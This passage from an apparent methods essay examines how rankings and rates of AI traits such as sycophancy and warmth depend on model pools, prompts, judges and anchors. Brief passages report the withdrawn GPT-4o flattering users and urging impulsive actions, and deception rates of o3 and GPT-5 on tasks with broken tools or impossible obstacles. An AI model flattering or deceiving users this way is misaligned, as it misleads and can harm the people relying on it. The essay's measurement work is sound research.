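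A more realistic concern is that errors build up along the chain. Suppose each step has a standard error of 5 points. Over nine steps, the standard error grows to 15 points (5 × √9), for a margin of about 30 points either way. More votes between the linking models would reduce the error as long as the Bradley-Terry model holds, but a site can collect those votes only while both models are available.

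#### Old votes on old prompts

A retired model's results also depend on the prompts people wrote while it was on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues found that Russian prompts rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. If a model was good at Russian but left in 2023, that ability would have had little chance to affect its results.

One leaderboard simulation used four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. Early votes came mostly from the first task and later votes mostly from the second. In one run all four models stayed throughout, and in the other D was retired halfway. Retiring D changed the final order, moving A and D down and B and C up.

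Suppose that all the early prompts use the first task and all the later ones use the second. If D stays, B wins 55% of its comparisons with D overall, which on its own implies a lead of 35 points. If D retires early, B's recorded win rate against D stays at 90%, which implies a lead of 382 points. More votes under the same conditions wouldn't fix this, because B and D would still never be compared on the second task, where the results would be different.

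Uneven sampling can cause a similar problem when the Bradley-Terry model is false, because pairs that are compared more often count for more. Arena's April 2026 policy usually gives public models an equal chance of appearing, with some adjustments. A leaderboard could also reweight its votes so that all compared pairs count equally, but this wouldn't supply results for pairs that were never compared or determine which models should be in the pool.

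### Removing one model from the votes

The most direct way to test whether a ranking depends on the pool is to delete one model's votes and refit the scores. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) did this in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, using the same 57,477 votes, which cover 64 models. They estimated which model had the most influence on the overall order, then removed it and the 6.2% of votes that involved it. Of the remaining models, 28 changed rank, one of them by 10 places, and they counted five changes in top-10 membership.

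The overall order changed little. Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on how many pairs stay in the same order, fell by 0.03. That means about 30 of the 1,953 pairs of remaining models swapped places, and the model that moved 10 places must account for at least 10 of them.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues repeated the test on other sets of comparisons. The table shows the results for the ones that involve language models.

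| Comparisons | Votes removed with the model | Models that changed rank | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena, human votes | 6.2% | 28 | 10 places |
| Arena, language-model judges | 6.2% | 25 | 5 places |
| Vision Arena | 14.1% | 2 | 2 places |
| WebDev Arena | 23.2% | 5 | 2 places |
| MT-Bench | 30.3% | 0 | 0 places |

The paper's largest change, 13 places, comes from basketball results, not language models.

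Models with more comparisons tended to have more influence, although the correlation was modest (0.41). The rankings may therefore have changed because a particular rival left or because many votes were removed with it. Oyarhoseini and colleagues didn't compare their results with those from removing the same number of votes at random.

By a rough calculation, removing 6.2% of the votes at random would typically move the score of an average model in the 64-model set by about 2 points. Such a model has about 1,800 votes, which gives its score a standard error of about 8 points. In a crowded part of the ranking, a 2-point change could move the model by about one place. A shift of 10 places is harder to explain by random removal, unless the model had unusually few votes.

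#### Comparing with random removal

Fleisig and colleagues made that comparison using a later set of about 100,000 Arena votes on 55 models. They first removed whole families, such as all the Claude models. They ranked only the models outside the family, once with votes on the family's models included and once without, so that a model wouldn't count as having moved up just because a rival left the list.

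Including a family moved other models by up to 4 places. The Claude family had the most influence, probably because its strongest model appeared in 14,000 comparisons, compared with 10,000 for the next most active model. Some models also ranked higher when the rest of their own family was included. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, rose two places. Removing the same number of votes at random reproduced some of these shifts, but not the largest gains from the ChatGPT, Llama and Command R families.

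Fleisig and colleagues then removed one model at a time. For 38% of models, including or excluding one other model made more difference than removing the same number of random votes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the strongest effect, lifting six models by one to three places.

The 38% figure probably overstates the true dependence on the pool. The comparison used only five random trials for each removed model. Even if removing a model were no different from removing random votes, its effect would exceed that of all five trials up to one time in six. Searching many possible removals for the most influential one makes such a result even more likely. Hundreds of random trials would give a much better estimate of how large an effect chance alone can produce.

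### Adding copies of a third model

Fleisig and colleagues also looked for the largest effect that adding models could have. For each model, they found the other model whose copies would help it most, and added ten copies of it. These copies do well against the model's rivals but badly against the model itself. Models usually rose between 1 and 7 places, but one rose 15 places, from 19th to 4th.

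This can happen even without noise. In the earlier example, A beats B in 55% of comparisons and C in 60%, while B beats C in 90%. With all three pairs compared equally often, B leads A by 51 points. If ten copies of C join and all pairs are still compared equally often, B's lead grows to about 235 points. A still beats B in 55% of their direct comparisons, but those are now a twelfth of each one's total comparisons. The Borda count has the same weakness, which is why Fleisig and colleagues expected to find it here.

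The experiment doesn't isolate this effect, however, because each copy repeated the original model's recorded results instead of collecting new votes. If a model had been lucky in 20 comparisons with the original, ten copies would repeat that luck ten times. With real copies, new votes would average out some of the luck. The 15-place rise therefore combines dependence on the pool with amplified noise, and it is also the largest rise found in a search over every possible helper.

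The models that moved the most places tended to rank just below a cluster of models with slightly higher scores, so changes in score show the size of these effects better than changes in rank.

#### Would a larger leaderboard be safer?

The data are old, and the sample is small compared with Arena's main text leaderboard, which has over 5 million votes and about 300 models. Fleisig and colleagues think their results apply most directly to Arena's smaller leaderboards, such as code and search, which have around 100,000 votes.

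They tested the effect of dataset size by cutting their data to a quarter and by doubling it. When they kept the number of copies the same and gave each copy proportionally more comparisons, the boosts stayed about the same or grew slightly. But they expanded the data by resampling existing votes, so the larger sets repeated the same chance results and can't show what 5 million separate votes would do. New votes should reduce the part of the boost that is noise and leave the part that comes from the Bradley-Terry model being wrong.

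#### Giving top models' wins more weight

Fleisig and colleagues propose a remedy based on a voting rule in which each lower place is worth much less than the one above. They first rank the models by their head-to-head win rates, then give each win by the model at rank r the weight

w = (1 − β) + β / r

and fit the Bradley-Terry model to the weighted results. If β is 0, every win counts equally. If β is 0.75, the top model's wins have a weight of 1 and the tenth model's wins have a weight of 0.325.

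| β | Average best boost from ten copies | Largest boost | Rank correlation with the ordinary ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.74 places | 15 places | 1 |
| 0.50 | 2.63 places | 10 places | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 2.81 places | 8 places | 0.946 |
| 1 | 4.39 places | 12 places | 0.852 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer a β of 0.75, which cuts the largest boost from 15 places to 8. The average boost rises slightly, so this setting mainly prevents extreme cases. It also changes the ranking even when no one has added a copy. A rank correlation of 0.946 means about 40 of the 1,485 pairs of models swap places. They also mention a simpler defence, which is to stop developers from submitting many similar models at once.

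### What carries over to traits

The number of places a model moves on Arena doesn't carry over to a ranking of warmth or sycophancy, because it depends on how close together the models' scores are. Some traits separate models much more clearly than overall preference does. For example, the two versions of Llama 4 Maverick differed in enthusiasm on nearly every prompt. Kindness rankings may be more like Arena's, with several models only a few points apart.

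The mathematics carries over because the Bradley-Terry model works the same way whatever question the judges answer, but the balance between the problems is likely to be different. The 57,477 Arena votes average about 29 for each pair of models. EigenBench's main kindness ranking had over 1,000 comparisons per pair, because language models can judge far more answers than volunteers can. Researchers who use language models as judges can also compare every pair equally often, keep the prompts fixed and save replies before models are retired. This lets them avoid most of the noise and missing links that affect Arena, but more verdicts won't remove true dependence on the pool.

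Researchers do not yet know whether trait rankings depend on the pool more than preference rankings do. They could test this with existing verdicts by leaving out each model in turn, fitting the scores again, and comparing the changes with those from removing the same number of verdicts at random, several hundred times.

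## Rating each model on its own

The simplest way to keep other models from affecting a model's score is to rate it on its own. Researchers do this in three ways. A judge can grade a single reply with a number, such as 7 out of 10 for warmth. A judge can also work through a checklist, deciding whether the reply shows each of several described behaviours, such as opening with a compliment or abandoning a correct claim when the user objects. Or someone can calculate a rate by counting how many replies in a sample show a particular behaviour.

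Adding a model to the pool can't directly change any of these scores. But a grade depends on how the judge uses the scale, a checklist score depends on which items are on the list, and a rate depends on the prompts.

### What OpenAI counted

Krishna and colleagues cite a fall in sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6%. These figures come from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), the launch post for the model that replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI measured them on prompts it had designed to elicit sycophancy. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety report published the same day, lists the underlying scores as 0.145 for GPT-4o, 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before it answers. All three models answered the same fixed set of messages.

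The launch post treats the number as a share of replies, while the system card calls it a score. An average score of 0.145 could mean that 14.5% of replies were fully sycophantic or that nearly all were slightly so. The launch post's wording fits the first reading better.

OpenAI also took a random sample of replies to real users. Sycophancy was 69% less common with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. These drops are roughly in line with the 64% drop on the fixed messages. But OpenAI didn't report how often sycophancy occurred in real use, and a fall from 10% to 3% is the same 70% drop as a fall from 1% to 0.3%. The 5.2% rate comes from messages that could provoke a bad reply, so it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT flattered real users.

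A rate also depends on what counts as the behaviour. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the version of GPT-4o the company withdrew flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Counting only compliments would have missed the last three behaviours.

### How a rate depends on its prompts

If a sample contains two kinds of prompt, and p is the share of the first kind, then

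overall rate = p × (rate on the first kind) + (1 − p) × (rate on the second kind)

In an invented example, model A flatters in 20% of its replies about users' creative work and 2% of its replies in factual disputes. For model B, the rates are 10% and 8%.

| Prompts in the sample | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Half creative work, half disputes | 11% | 9% |
| One-fifth creative work, four-fifths disputes | 5.6% | 8.4% |

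The order reverses even though neither model has changed and there is no third model. The mix of prompts affects the order here much as the mix of opponents does in a Bradley-Terry ranking.

OpenAI's figures for deception show how large the effect can be. They compare o3, an earlier reasoning model, with the reasoning version of GPT-5.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about an image that is missing | 87% | 9% | 9.7 |
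| Web research with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 5.5 |
| Coding tasks with an insurmountable obstacle | 47% | 17% | 2.8 |
| Conversations typical of ChatGPT | 4.8% | 2.1% | 2.3 |

GPT-5 is more honest in every row, but the improvement varies about fourfold. During training, OpenAI rewarded GPT-5 for admitting when it could not complete tasks like those in the first three rows, which may be why its honesty improved more on those tasks than in ordinary conversations.

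A model's rate can also depend on other models if they are used to choose the prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety tests built around cases that existing models did not yet handle well, and notes that the error rates don't represent average traffic. Suppose an old and a new model each flatter on 10% of ordinary prompts, with no connection between the two sets of prompts. If a researcher tests both models only on the prompts where the old one flattered, and both answer consistently, the old model will score 100% and the new one about 10%. The new model will look ten times better, although both flatter equally often in ordinary use. A random sample of real conversations avoids this bias, which makes the fall in GPT-5's sycophancy toward its users more convincing.

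### Grades and hidden comparisons

A grade can capture a general impression of warmth that would be hard to break into a list. But judges tend to use only part of the scale. Yagubyan (*The Coin Flip Judge?*, 2026) had GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini grade two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per answer. The averages were 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Yagubyan had picked good answers, so high grades were reasonable, but they left little room to show that one answer was better.

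*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* cites work in which the same judge gave materially different scores when it repeated a task, and other work in which scores depended on the scale. Replacing the judge can also change scores. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with its latest ones, because its graders, policies and datasets have changed. Changing the grader affects rates as well as grades if a language model decides which replies to count.

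A grade can also contain a hidden comparison. People rating themselves may have their neighbours in mind (the reference-group effect), and people rating a series of items compare each item with the rest. The psychologist Allen Parducci described this second habit in his range-frequency theory of 1965, which drew on experiments where people sorted items such as numbers into categories from small to large. According to the theory,

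rating = w × (position between the lowest and highest items) + (1 − w) × (position by rank)

Both positions range from 0 to 1, and w is often about 0.5. The table applies the formula to a reply with a true warmth of 6. A person sees the reply among four others, then rates it on a scale from 1 to 7.

| True warmth of the five replies | Position in the range | Position by rank | Rating of the reply at 6 |
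|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, 6, 10 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 5.1 |
| 0, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 3.6 |
| 5, 6, 8, 9, 10 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 2.4 |

The same reply can get a 5 in one series of replies and a 2 in another. So when people grade several chatbots in one sitting, the comparison pool for each chatbot includes the others, even if the graders weren't asked to compare them.

A language model that grades each reply in a fresh conversation has no other replies to compare it with. It may still have learned a standard from the chatbot replies in its training data, in which case "warm" could mean warmer than those replies.

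Context clearly matters when a judge sees several replies together. Tripathi and colleagues had two Llama 3 models rank three replies, then replaced one. The order of the other two reversed in 7% to 17% of cases, and more often when the replaced reply came first. Range-frequency theory doesn't predict these reversals, because it says context shifts ratings without changing their order. Some of the reversals may be ordinary inconsistency.

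### Grading replies or choosing between them

Tripathi and colleagues also had four open-weight models judge pairs of replies that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well. When the models graded each reply separately, they gave both the same score in 85% to 93% of cases. When they compared the replies directly, they declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, even though they were allowed to.

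A coarse scale would produce many identical grades anyway. But when one reply broke the instructions, the better reply usually got the higher grade, and it was usually chosen in direct comparisons too. When the worse reply was rewritten to sound more assertive, the direct comparisons became much less accurate, but the grades barely changed.

This is good evidence for grading when tone is irrelevant, but for many traits tone is part of what researchers want to measure. One of the experiment's distractors was a more polite and accommodating tone, which should affect a grade for warmth but not one for formatting. The stability of grades could therefore be a weakness when measuring traits like warmth.

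Yagubyan's two judges also chose between the answers they had graded, again 50 times per question. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question disagreed with the majority, and on 28% of questions more than 20% disagreed. The average gap between the two answers' grades was only 0.19 points with one judge and 0.36 with the other. Yagubyan concludes that forced choices can exaggerate weak or nonexistent differences in quality.

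The differences may be small, but many of them were real. On about three in ten questions, the judge gave the same verdict in all 50 attempts, even though the order of the answers was random. A judge that couldn't tell the answers apart would almost never be that consistent. Having the judge choose between answers seems to have revealed differences that would hardly show in grades near the top of the scale, but a choice doesn't measure the size of the difference.

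Pairwise verdicts also depend on the wording of the question and on the judge. Rewording the instruction without changing its meaning changed Yagubyan's majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested, and the two judges agreed on 76% of questions. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports a similar 78% agreement for subjective comparisons. In *MindTailor* (2026), which used language models to compare emotional support, pairs of judges agreed on 66% to 76% of verdicts, and on 82% to 91% when neither judge declared a tie.

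Brocai and Becker (2026) defend pairwise judging against figures like these in *Pair Difficulty Matters*. They argue that most inconsistent verdicts involve closely matched pairs, where a mistake does little harm to the overall ranking. In a simulation and on two sets of human-rated texts, a judge's consistency correlated only weakly with the accuracy of its ranking. Yagubyan deliberately chose closely matched answers, so the 13.6% would probably be lower for a typical pair of models. The defence is less reassuring for a trait on which most models are nearly level, because most pairs are then hard to judge.

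#### Do narrower questions help?

*JudgeProfile* (2026) found that asking judges specific questions, as a checklist does, made no difference on average to how often they agreed. It tested 19 judges on 87 attributes of replies. With a single reading, two judges agreed on 76.5% of attributes and 76.7% of overall preferences. Agreement was 81.0% on a core set of 20 attributes, which the researchers had selected partly because individual judges answered them consistently.

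Agreement rose to about 90% under a stricter procedure that counted only attributes on which both judges gave a clear answer. Every pair of judges then agreed more on attributes than on overall preference, but this result excludes the cases where judges were unsure. The judges were also still comparing replies, so the study is better evidence for asking well-chosen questions than for using checklists on single replies.

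### Does comparison prevent drift?

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, argue for scoring models by comparison. They tested nine models in Chinese and English. Questions about recognizing emotions had correct answers, but the researchers scored replies to distressed users by pairwise comparison. They chose Elo ratings over Likert scales to reduce "judge drift" and inconsistency, and described Elo as a "robust, longitudinal framework".

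The argument works for some kinds of drift. If a judge starts scoring every reply one point higher, both replies in a pair gain a point and the verdict stays the same. If the judge instead starts to penalize bullet points, models that use them will lose more comparisons, and the ratings will drift.

The claim that Elo ratings are longitudinal, meaning they can track change over time, holds only under another condition. Suppose developers replace two models with warmer ones after a year, and by then the judge scores the same responses one point higher.

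| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| True warmth of the two models | 4 and 5 | 6 and 7 |
| Judge's grades | 4 and 5 | 7 and 8 |
| Gap between the two models | 1 | 1 |

The grades exaggerate the rise, showing three points instead of two, while comparisons within each year show no rise. Saving the first year's replies would solve both problems. If the new judge gives the first model's old replies a 5, its successor's 7 is a true rise of two points. Comparing the old and new replies directly would show that the new ones are warmer. Elo ratings can therefore track change only if something in the pool stays the same from year to year.

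Lv and colleagues rated their nine models once and describe no fixed reference for later rounds, so their results don't show whether the ratings stay stable over time. Their comparisons also included a rating scale, because the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, marked the size of each win with one to five plus signs. Bigger wins moved the ratings further. A judge could use that scale inconsistently, just as it could a Likert scale.

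The researchers checked the judge, Gemini, against three psychologists. Its overall agreement with them, measured by kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.64. GPT-5 scored slightly higher at 0.67, but Gemini agreed with the psychologists much more about which reply sounded natural. Gemini was also one of the nine models being compared, although it judged replies without seeing the models' names.

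One of the study's conclusions is hard to support without an absolute measure. GPT-5 came last in the Chinese conversations, with a rating of 825, and eighth in the English ones, with 949. After converting the ratings to z-scores, Lv and colleagues concluded that GPT-5 leans towards English in conversation. But each language has its own ratings, so the scores show only that GPT-5 did better against the other eight models in English than in Chinese. Five of those models come from Chinese developers. If they are especially good in Chinese, GPT-5 would rank lower there even if its own replies were equally good in both languages.

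The study also includes counts, such as how often a model opened with a stock phrase like "I understand how you feel". Unlike the ratings, these counts would stay the same if the other eight models were replaced.

### Both kinds of score on one page

EQ-Bench, a public leaderboard for emotional intelligence, has published both kinds of score side by side. In the leaderboard's May 2025 version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how models handled difficult role-plays. The main column gave an Elo score from pairwise comparisons on eight criteria, including empathy and depth of insight. Eleven other columns graded features such as "warm", "compliant" and "moralising" from 0 to 10, and these grades did not affect the Elo score.

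The page coloured each grade by how it compared with other models' grades, from purple for low to yellow for high. If every model scored between 8.0 and 8.8 for warmth, the model at 8.0 would appear purple despite being nearly as warm as the rest. If a model with a grade of 3 were added, the 8.0 would shift towards yellow. The colours are therefore norm-referenced even though the grades are absolute, so a reader who scans the colours sees how the models rank against each other.

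The "compliant" column also shows why a checklist can be useful. EQ-Bench defined compliance as willingness to follow instructions or agree with the user, so a model could get a high grade for formatting a table as requested or for endorsing a user's mistaken belief. Only the second is sycophantic, and a checklist with a separate question for each would distinguish them.

### Matching the measure to the question

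| Question | Suitable measure | What must stay the same between measurements |
|---|---|---|
| How often do users get sycophantic replies? | Rate in a random sample of real conversations | Definition and grader |
| Did retraining reduce sycophancy? | Rate for both versions on fixed prompts | Prompts, definition and grader |
| What form does the sycophancy take? | Checklist | Prompts, list and grader |
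| How warm do the replies seem overall? | Grade | Prompts, judge, scale and any other replies the judge sees |
| Which of two models seems warmer? | Direct comparison | Prompts and judge |

Answering the first two questions requires a rate, but real conversations are a poor way to study rare behaviour. If a model encourages a delusion in one reply out of 1,000, a random sample of 10,000 replies will contain about ten cases, too few to show reliably whether a new version has halved that rate. Prompts that provoke the behaviour produce enough cases to compare the two versions, but the resulting rate won't show how often users encounter it.

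## Tying comparative scores to a fixed reference

Comparisons pick up small differences between replies that grades often miss, so researchers have a good reason to keep using them. But to follow a trait over time, researchers also need an anchor, which is a model, response or test item that they keep unchanged from one pool to the next so that they can put scores from different pools on one scale.

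### Fixing one model's score

Chatbot Arena set the open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B at 1114 points and scored every other model relative to it. This stops scores from moving just because the pool's average has moved. In the earlier sycophancy example, fixing the middle model at 1500 would have kept the former leader at 1674 when a more sycophantic model replaced the least sycophantic one.

The number 1114 is as arbitrary as the usual average of 1500 and doesn't describe any behaviour. If a model scored 100 points above the anchor in a sycophancy ranking, readers wouldn't know how often either one flatters.

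Fixing one model's score doesn't prevent reversals either. In the earlier example with A, B and C, if A were fixed at 1500, B would still overtake it when C joins, rising from 1465 to 1551.

An anchored score is easy to check because it predicts a win rate against a named model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Beam's developer, Reflection, describes an in-house ranking of chatbots on conversational quality. Reflection compared each candidate with six anchor models, from weak to strong, on 455 prompts, and fixed the score of one rival, GLM 5.2, at 1000. Beam scored about 1044, which predicted a 56.5% win rate against GLM 5.2. Human raters preferred Beam in 56.3% of comparisons.

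### Linking two pools through shared anchors

When the makers of the SAT linked each exam to earlier editions, they relied on material that the editions shared. Models that appear in two pools can do the same job for trait scores. Suppose two anchors are in both an old pool and a new one:

| Anchor | Old pool | New pool | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1400 | 1450 | 50 |
| Second | 1500 | 1550 | 50 |

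Both anchors score 50 points higher in the new pool, so subtracting 50 from a new score converts it to the old scale. A new model that scores 1600 in the new pool would score 1550 on the old scale.

Now suppose the anchors score 1420 and 1580 in the new pool, moves of 20 and 80 points. No single shift fits both, so the newcomer's score depends on the conversion method.

| Method | Newcomer's 1600 on the old scale |
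|---|---|
| Subtract the first anchor's shift | 1580 |
| Subtract the average shift | 1550 |
| Subtract the second anchor's shift | 1520 |
| Draw a straight line through both anchors | about 1513 |

Some disagreement between anchors is normal. If every score has an independent standard error of 10 points, the difference between the two shifts has a standard error of 20. Shifts of 40 and 60 are then only one standard error apart, but shifts of 20 and 80 are three apart, which suggests that the two scales differ by more than a constant offset.

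The gap between the anchors has grown from 100 points to 160. One possible cause is a more consistent judge, which would stretch every gap. A third anchor that scored 1300 in the old pool should then score about 1260 now. Another possibility is that the second anchor happens to do well against the new rivals or on the new prompts. The third anchor should then have risen by about 20 points, like the first, to about 1320. A straight line always fits two anchors perfectly, so the fit can't show which explanation is right.

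If the scale has stretched, the straight line is the right conversion. If one anchor is the exception, researchers can leave it out but should still publish its shift, because otherwise they could choose whichever anchors gave the answer they wanted.

A single reference can be badly misleading. *Terminal-style Mathematical Modeling Bench* (2026) scores models' answers to open-ended modelling problems against those of prize-winning human teams. One problem asks whether momentum in tennis is real. Ten of the eleven winning papers concluded that it is, but the benchmark's only anchor had been the eleventh, which concluded that it isn't. When scored against all eleven papers, a model gets 0.909 if it agrees with the majority and 0.091 if it agrees with the old anchor.

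Even with many anchors, linking depends on the Bradley-Terry model giving the same gaps between language models in both pools. In EigenBench, Chang and colleagues kept the average score of four language models fixed, but two of the four still changed places.

### Keeping an anchor the same

A company that hosts a model can update it under the same name or withdraw it. If an unannounced update makes an anchor warmer, every other model will appear to have become colder.

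Models with open weights avoid this problem because anyone can save a copy and run it years later, even on new prompts. Researchers still have to use the same system prompt, sampling settings and software, since changing any of these can change the replies.

Stored responses are simpler still, because a saved reply stays the same whatever happens to the model that wrote it. But each reply answers only one prompt, and it can't be used in a conversation where the user's next message depends on what the model says.

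Saved replies can also become outdated or too easy to beat. When Reflection trained Beam to hold better conversations, a judge compared each new reply with a saved one from another model. Reflection checked the saved replies for errors and outdated information, and dropped the 2.6% of prompts for which no candidate reply passed. Beam beat the weakest saved replies so consistently from the start that they were useless for training, and by the end the same was true of replies from mid-sized models. A trait measure would have a similar problem if every new chatbot sounded warmer than all the saved replies.

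The judge also has to stay the same. Reflection collected new human ratings every two weeks and found that people's priorities changed as Beam improved. With early versions, raters' overall preference depended most on whether a reply covered everything the user had asked. With later versions, coverage mattered less and focus mattered more. Reflection therefore recalibrated its automated judge regularly to keep it in line with people's priorities. But scores from before and after a recalibration come from different judges, so the new judge should also reassess the saved replies.

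Some benchmarks use a fixed group of reference models. *Scientist World* (2026), which tests how well models can do research, compares later models with a set chosen once, using numbers frozen at publication. Such a group gradually stops resembling the models people use, just as an IQ test's norm group becomes dated, but it remains a good baseline for measuring change.

### Anchors at the right part of the scale

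*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested how the choice of reference models affects predictions of ability, rather than traits. A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right and their scores no longer separate them. The researchers wanted to know whether they could predict how well a model would do on hard problems from the way it solves easy ones. They showed a language-model judge two correct solutions to the same problem and asked which came from the more capable model.

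Seven or eight older models served as references. The researchers already knew how these models did on hard problems, so they could measure how strongly the judge responded to a known gap in ability:

log-odds that the judge prefers R to S = k × (ability of R − ability of S)

A consistent judge has a high k. The researchers could then use each reference to estimate a newcomer's ability:

ability of newcomer = ability of R + (log-odds that the judge prefers the newcomer to R) / k

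They averaged these estimates, giving more weight to benchmarks where the judge had been more precise, and pulled the result slightly towards the references' average.

Dividing the log-odds by k puts results from different judges in the same unit. Suppose one judge prefers the better of two references in 73% of comparisons when their abilities are one unit apart. The log-odds are about 1, so k is about 1. If this judge prefers a newcomer to a reference of ability 0.5 in 82% of comparisons, the log-odds are about 1.5, and the newcomer's estimated ability is 0.5 + 1.5/1 = 2. A more consistent judge with a k of 2 would prefer the newcomer in about 95% of comparisons. The log-odds would then be about 3, and the estimate would still be 0.5 + 3/2 = 2.

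On the 16 newest models, the method's mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assuming that every newcomer was as good as the average reference. Having the judge instead grade each solution from 1 to 10 and calibrating the grades with the same references gave an error of 1.01.

The researchers then repeated the predictions with smaller sets of references. Removing the strong references made the predictions much worse than removing the weak ones did. The researchers suggest that strong references help locate newcomers, especially those better than most of the reference set.

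Predictions also failed when the new models were of a different kind from the references. In early 2025, the test cases began to include models trained to reason at length, but all the references were older models without that training. In mathematics, the judge underestimated five reasoning models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. The mean squared error for those five was 6.20, compared with 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period.

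#### What carries over to traits

The calibration should carry over if researchers have an independent measure of the trait for each reference model. For example, they could count how often each reference flatters on a fixed set of prompts, and check whether the judge's preferences follow those rates. If they do, comparing a new model with the references would give an estimate of its flattery rate. Researchers could usually count the new model's flattery directly too, so this would mainly save work when counting takes many hours of human reading.

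The finding about strong references needs care when applied to traits. Newer models tend to be more capable, so they usually land near or above the top of a capability scale, but a trait can move in either direction. If developers are trying to make their models less sycophantic, the least sycophantic anchors will be the most useful. A researcher who doesn't know which way a trait will move needs anchors at both ends of the scale.

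The failure with reasoning models could also occur with traits. If all the anchors express warmth through sympathetic phrases, a judge calibrated on them could underestimate the warmth of a new model that says little but offers a lot of practical help.

### Two reference points

A single anchor fixes the starting point of a scale, but two can also fix the unit, just as the Celsius scale used the freezing and boiling points of water. Reflection used this method to combine results from different benchmarks while developing Beam. For each benchmark it chose a lower reference model, whose performance it wanted Beam to match or exceed, and a stronger upper one as a target. It then calculated

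rescaled score = (model's score − lower reference) / (upper reference − lower reference)

The lower reference gets 0 and the upper one gets 1, but a model can score below 0 or above 1. Reflection averaged the rescaled scores within categories such as instruction-following and safety, then averaged the categories.

As Beam improved, Reflection replaced the upper references with stronger models. It warns that the combined scores are directly comparable only when they use the same references. For example, if the lower reference scores 20 and the upper one 60, a model that scores 50 gets 0.75. If a model that scores 80 replaces the upper reference, the same 50 becomes 0.50.

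Changing a reference can even reverse the order of two models. Suppose a researcher measures candour with two tests: how often a model is frank about a user's weak writing, and how often it sticks to a correct fact when the user objects. The lower reference scores 20% on both tests, and the upper reference scores 60% on both. The researcher then replaces the upper reference with one that scores 80% on the first test and still scores 60% on the second.

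| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Frank about weak writing | 50% | 40% |
| Sticks to the fact | 40% | 48% |
| Combined score, original references | 0.625 | 0.600 |
| Combined score, new upper reference on the first test | 0.500 | 0.517 |

The new reference makes each percentage point on the first test worth less, so the second test has more influence on the total. Publishing the original percentages would let readers see that neither model had changed.

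Two anchors could also give a pairwise warmth ranking a stable unit. A researcher could set a cold model at 0 and a warm one at 100, and a more consistent judge would no longer stretch the scale. The anchors have to be far apart, though. If the gap between them has a standard error of 15 Elo points, the unit is uncertain by 5% when the gap is 300 points and by 50% when it is 30. Reflection notes that its confidence intervals leave out uncertainty in the references.

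### Example replies as anchors

In 2004, Gary King and colleagues introduced anchoring vignettes, a method researchers later applied to self-ratings of conscientiousness. They wanted to compare how much say people in different countries felt they had in government. Chinese respondents rated their own say higher than Mexican respondents did, even though Mexico had competitive elections and China did not. Respondents also rated the same short descriptions of invented people with more or less political influence. Relative to their ratings of these people, Chinese respondents placed themselves lower than Mexican respondents did.

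The same method could correct for a change of judge. Suppose two judges rate warmth from 1 to 7. Each grades one model and the same three example replies.

| | First judge, model A | Second judge, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Example with little warmth | 2 | 4 |
| Example with moderate warmth | 4 | 6 |
| Example with great warmth | 6 | 7 |
| The model's reply | 5 | 6 |
| Position among the examples | Between moderate and great | Level with moderate |

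Model B has the higher grade, but model A is warmer when measured against the examples.

The method assumes that each judge applies the same standard to the examples as to the models' replies, and that all the judges understand the examples in the same way. The first assumption could fail if a judge favours its own writing style and another model wrote the examples. The second could fail if one judge associates warmth with tone and another with practical help.

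Examples can also replace rival models in pairwise comparisons. For a user who asks whether a weak poem is ready to send to a magazine, a researcher could write four replies:

1. It names the poem's main weakness and recommends more work.
2. It praises a real strength, then explains the weakness.
3. It praises the whole poem and suggests one small change.
4. It calls the poem stunning and tells the user to send it today.

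A judge would compare each model's reply with each of the four examples and decide which of the two is more flattering. After a few hundred prompts, the researcher could report that a model's replies were more flattering than the third example on 30% of them. If every model became more flattering, every model's percentage would rise. Adding a third model could not change the order of two others, because the judge compares each model only with the examples.

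The examples would still shape the result, so a measure of warmth would need separate sets of examples for tone and practical help. Writing and checking four replies for each of several hundred prompts would also take a lot of work, though researchers would only have to do it once.

### Scales based on tasks

Another approach describes the tasks instead of using reference models. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025, published in *Nature* in 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rate the demands of each task on 18 scales. Each scale covers an ability, a kind of knowledge, or another source of difficulty such as length. The scales run from 0 to 5 or more, and every level has a written description and three example tasks. For instance, a question about where someone will look for a marble that another person has secretly moved might be level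 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

A language model applied these descriptions to 16,108 questions. Zhou and colleagues measure a model by how its success falls as the demand rises. In the supplement to their *Nature* paper, they say the resulting profile doesn't depend on which other models they tested. It still depends on the written scales and on the language model that applied them. The work covers only capabilities, although they consider adding safety-related demands a promising next step.

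A level on such a scale has a meaning, but a level 3 in one ability may be much harder to reach than a level 3 in another. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, tried to make the levels comparable by tying them to the world's population:

level = −log_B(share of people who would succeed)

If B is 10, one person in ten can do a level 1 task and one in a hundred can do a level 2 task.

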